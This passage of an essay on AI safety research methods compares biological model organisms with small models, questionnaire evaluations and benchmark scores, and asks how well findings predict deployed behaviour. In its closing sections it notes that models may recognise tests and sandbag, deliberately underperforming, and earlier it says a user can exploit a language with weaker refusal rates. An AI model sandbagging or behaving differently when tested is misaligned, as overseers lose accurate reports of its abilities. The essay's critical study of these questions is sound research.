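Some evidence suggests that small models are informative about larger ones. O'Brien and colleagues describe work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which small models' performance on particular tests predicted new abilities in larger models. Researchers at Anthropic have proposed a method for forecasting failures that appear only when very many people use a model. But other researchers have looked for "inverse scaling", tasks on which larger models do worse, and on such tasks results from small models would be misleading. Findings about abilities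 may also carry over to larger models better than findings about faults. Even if scores on a mathematics test rise predictably with model size, that is no evidence that a small model's tendency to deceive resembles a large model's.

Biologists tested how well yeast stands in for humans by replacing hundreds of yeast genes with human ones and counting how many worked. Alignment researchers could draw 100 published findings about small models at random and repeat each on several frontier models. If about 60 held up, the true share would likely be between roughly 50% and 70%. The share for each type of finding would probably be more useful than the total, as the breakdown by type of gene was in yeast. The sample needs to be random because researchers choosing which findings to repeat would tend to favour those they expect to hold up or those they expect to fail.

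The evidence on language is less encouraging. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, 2026) checked claims that a dataset covers a dozen or more languages by looking at each language separately, and found that they often failed. For self-harm and sexual content, they found no material originally written in the language for either of the two groups of African languages they studied. An average can hide this kind of gap. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests in nine languages and 60% in a tenth averages 95%, but a user looking for a weakness can make every request in the tenth language.

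*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* links the imbalance in research to worse safety in neglected languages. The link is plausible, but models also have less ordinary text to learn from in those languages, which could cause both the research imbalance and the worse safety.

The third convenient method is to ask a model what it would do. *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, the abstract of an undated talk, says that standard methods give a language model questionnaire-style prompts about its values or about imaginary situations. It says that an agent built on the same model, which can use tools and take actions, responds to such situations very differently. If so, a model's answers are a poor guide even to the behaviour of agents built on that model, and this easy test is least informative about the systems that can do the most damage.

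### Predictive validity before more tests

In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, a small gain in predictive validity can be more useful than running ten times as many tests. The same applies when a company uses safety test scores to choose among many versions of a model or many training methods. Having more candidates helps little if the scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves after release. Almost 94% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* rely on automated metrics, while 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% involve an audit. Researchers working this way can produce many scores without showing whether they predict that behaviour.

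Measuring predictive validity would mean comparing models' scores on a test before release with how often each misbehaved afterwards. Even with full access to the data, researchers would have few models to compare. If the correlation across 20 models were 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77. Successive models from one company also improve in many ways at once, so a useless test could correlate with good behaviour because test scores and behaviour both improve over time. Comparing versions of the same model that differ in one part of their training would be better.

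Interpretability research offers a good example of checking a method against practical results. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that people can understand each one. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave negative results for using these features on practical tasks and said it was giving the method lower priority. The review also describes a newer approach, pragmatic interpretability, which uses simpler tools and gets feedback from proxy tasks. Proxy tasks have the same weakness as mouse models, since success on them matters only as far as it predicts success on the real problem. But the team would not have known to give sparse autoencoders lower priority if it had never tested them on any task.

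Researchers could also say more about how unsure they are. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) scored alignment papers on how systematically they list their uncertainties and put numbers on the risk that remains. Scores were near zero in every area it audited. The paper devised its own scoring scheme, so the low scores partly reflect that researchers had not been asked to report uncertainty in that format.

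### Tools, access and the choice of topic

Economists found that engineered mice drew scientists into new work once the NIH had made the mice easier to get. We should expect easier access to affect AI research in a similar way, and the distribution of papers fits this. Anyone who can send text to a model can try red-teaming. Interpretability research requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders have only if the developer releases them. Enough developers do that 38% of safety papers analyse internals. Research on the harm models cause after release requires usage records, which companies rarely share, and few papers use them.

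This is only a pattern, and nobody seems to have tested it as Fiona Murray and her colleagues did for mice. The release of a powerful model that anyone can download would be a natural experiment. Analysts could check whether work on questions that need such a model grew faster afterwards than work on questions that don't. The comparison would be imperfect because companies choose what to release and when, perhaps in response to what researchers already want.

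Companies' prestige may also influence which topics other researchers study. In Strauss and colleagues' data, the companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. After accounting for topic, the odds of being among the 1% most cited were about 4.5 times as high for company papers. Better research could explain this, but so could better resources and better-known names. Whatever the reason, outsiders who follow the most cited work will follow the companies' choice of problems.

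### Rules that change more than paperwork

After the NIH rule on sex, many more studies included both sexes, but there was much weaker evidence that scientists analysed sex differences properly. Similarly, an AI developer can truthfully say that its safety data cover 12 languages even if, for some of those languages, the data contain nothing on self-harm written by a speaker. Onuoha and colleagues therefore recommend checking coverage language by language.

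AI companies publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would trigger stronger safeguards. According to *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. An auditor can easily count the risks each framework names. But to find out whether a framework affects anything, the auditor would need to know whether the company said in advance which test result would delay a release, and whether it followed through when that result came in.

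Counting evaluations would be a poor way to judge such a rule, for the same reason that counting papers with female mice was. A company could run twice as many tests but choose ones its models are sure to pass.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Mice have barely changed since 1990, so scientists can spend decades learning how well they stand in for people. AI models change within months. O'Brien and colleagues finished collecting survey answers in March 2025 and warned in May that new reasoning models had already raised problems the survey did not cover. A careful study of one model's faults may be out of date by the time it is published, and alignment researchers can't wait decades for their basic research to become useful, as yeast and worm biologists did.

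The fast pace of AI development gives researchers new chances to test their predictions every few months. They could use today's smaller models to forecast how the next one will behave, publish the forecast, and check it when that model comes out. In biomedicine, scientists may have to wait years for a clinical trial to test predictions from a mouse model.

The hardest difference to deal with is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a mouse in a drug trial can't try to look healthy. O'Brien and colleagues describe the concern that models will sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous abilities. More respondents rated research on finding such hidden abilities than any other area. Psychologists have a milder version of the problem when participants guess what an experiment is for. In AI it could get worse with time, since more capable models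 are presumably better at telling a test from real use. A test that predicted behaviour well for past models could then stop doing so without any visible change in its scores. Researchers would have to repeat validation for every new model, and it would be most doubtful for the most capable ones.

Access is also more restricted than in biology. Scientists in many countries can buy the same strain of mouse, but the companies that own frontier models decide who may examine the models and how closely. These companies can also stop publishing. Strauss and colleagues found some sign that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they propose giving verified academics limited samples of usage records, giving accredited auditors more, and legally protecting companies that share. The NIH's agreement with DuPont is an encouraging precedent, although DuPont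 shared a mouse rather than records that might be used against it in court.

Simple organisms worked as stand-ins for people largely because yeast, worms and people inherited the same machinery from common ancestors. Some AI models also share an ancestor, because their developers started from the same downloadable model and trained it further. Findings should transfer best among these models. Models from different companies have no such shared ancestor, but they may develop similar features anyway because the companies train similar kinds of network on overlapping text. Biologists would call this convergence, and it is a weaker reason than common descent to expect a finding to carry over. Natural selection also kept the machinery of cell division the same, because organisms with a broken version died. No comparable pressure keeps the faults of two companies' models the same, particularly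 after each company has added its own alignment training.

### Starting where measurement is possible

Defenders of convenient research have a good argument in a young field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* matches research agendas to a list of core problems, and finds 24 on the difficulty of specifying human values but only six on corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. But the review presents its list as one view of the field. If people can't agree on the core problems, a researcher who gives up measurable work to pursue one of them may choose a problem that is both hard to measure and unimportant. Solving an easier version first is also a normal way to approach a hard problem, and it shows early whether a method works.

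Yeast is the strongest precedent for studying a convenient organism, since Hartwell could not have found the genes for cell division in human patients in the 1960s. But yeast biologists also searched for genes at random. The closest counterpart in alignment would be to study small, open models but look for faults broadly, without starting from a list of expected ones. One of the survey's respondents thought a broad search would be much harder than confirming abilities that researchers already suspect.

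The argument for starting with what is measurable also depends on people moving on later. In the gem-hunting game, players stopped looking after a decent find, and they had the least reason to explore when few rounds remained. Alignment researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years are in a similar position. A risky new approach has little time to produce results for the person who tries it, even if the whole field would benefit from knowing whether it works. Funders could change this by paying for a fixed number of attempts on neglected problems and by accepting clear explanations of failure as results. Alice would then have had something to show for her months on latent knowledge, and the next person to try would know where she got stuck.
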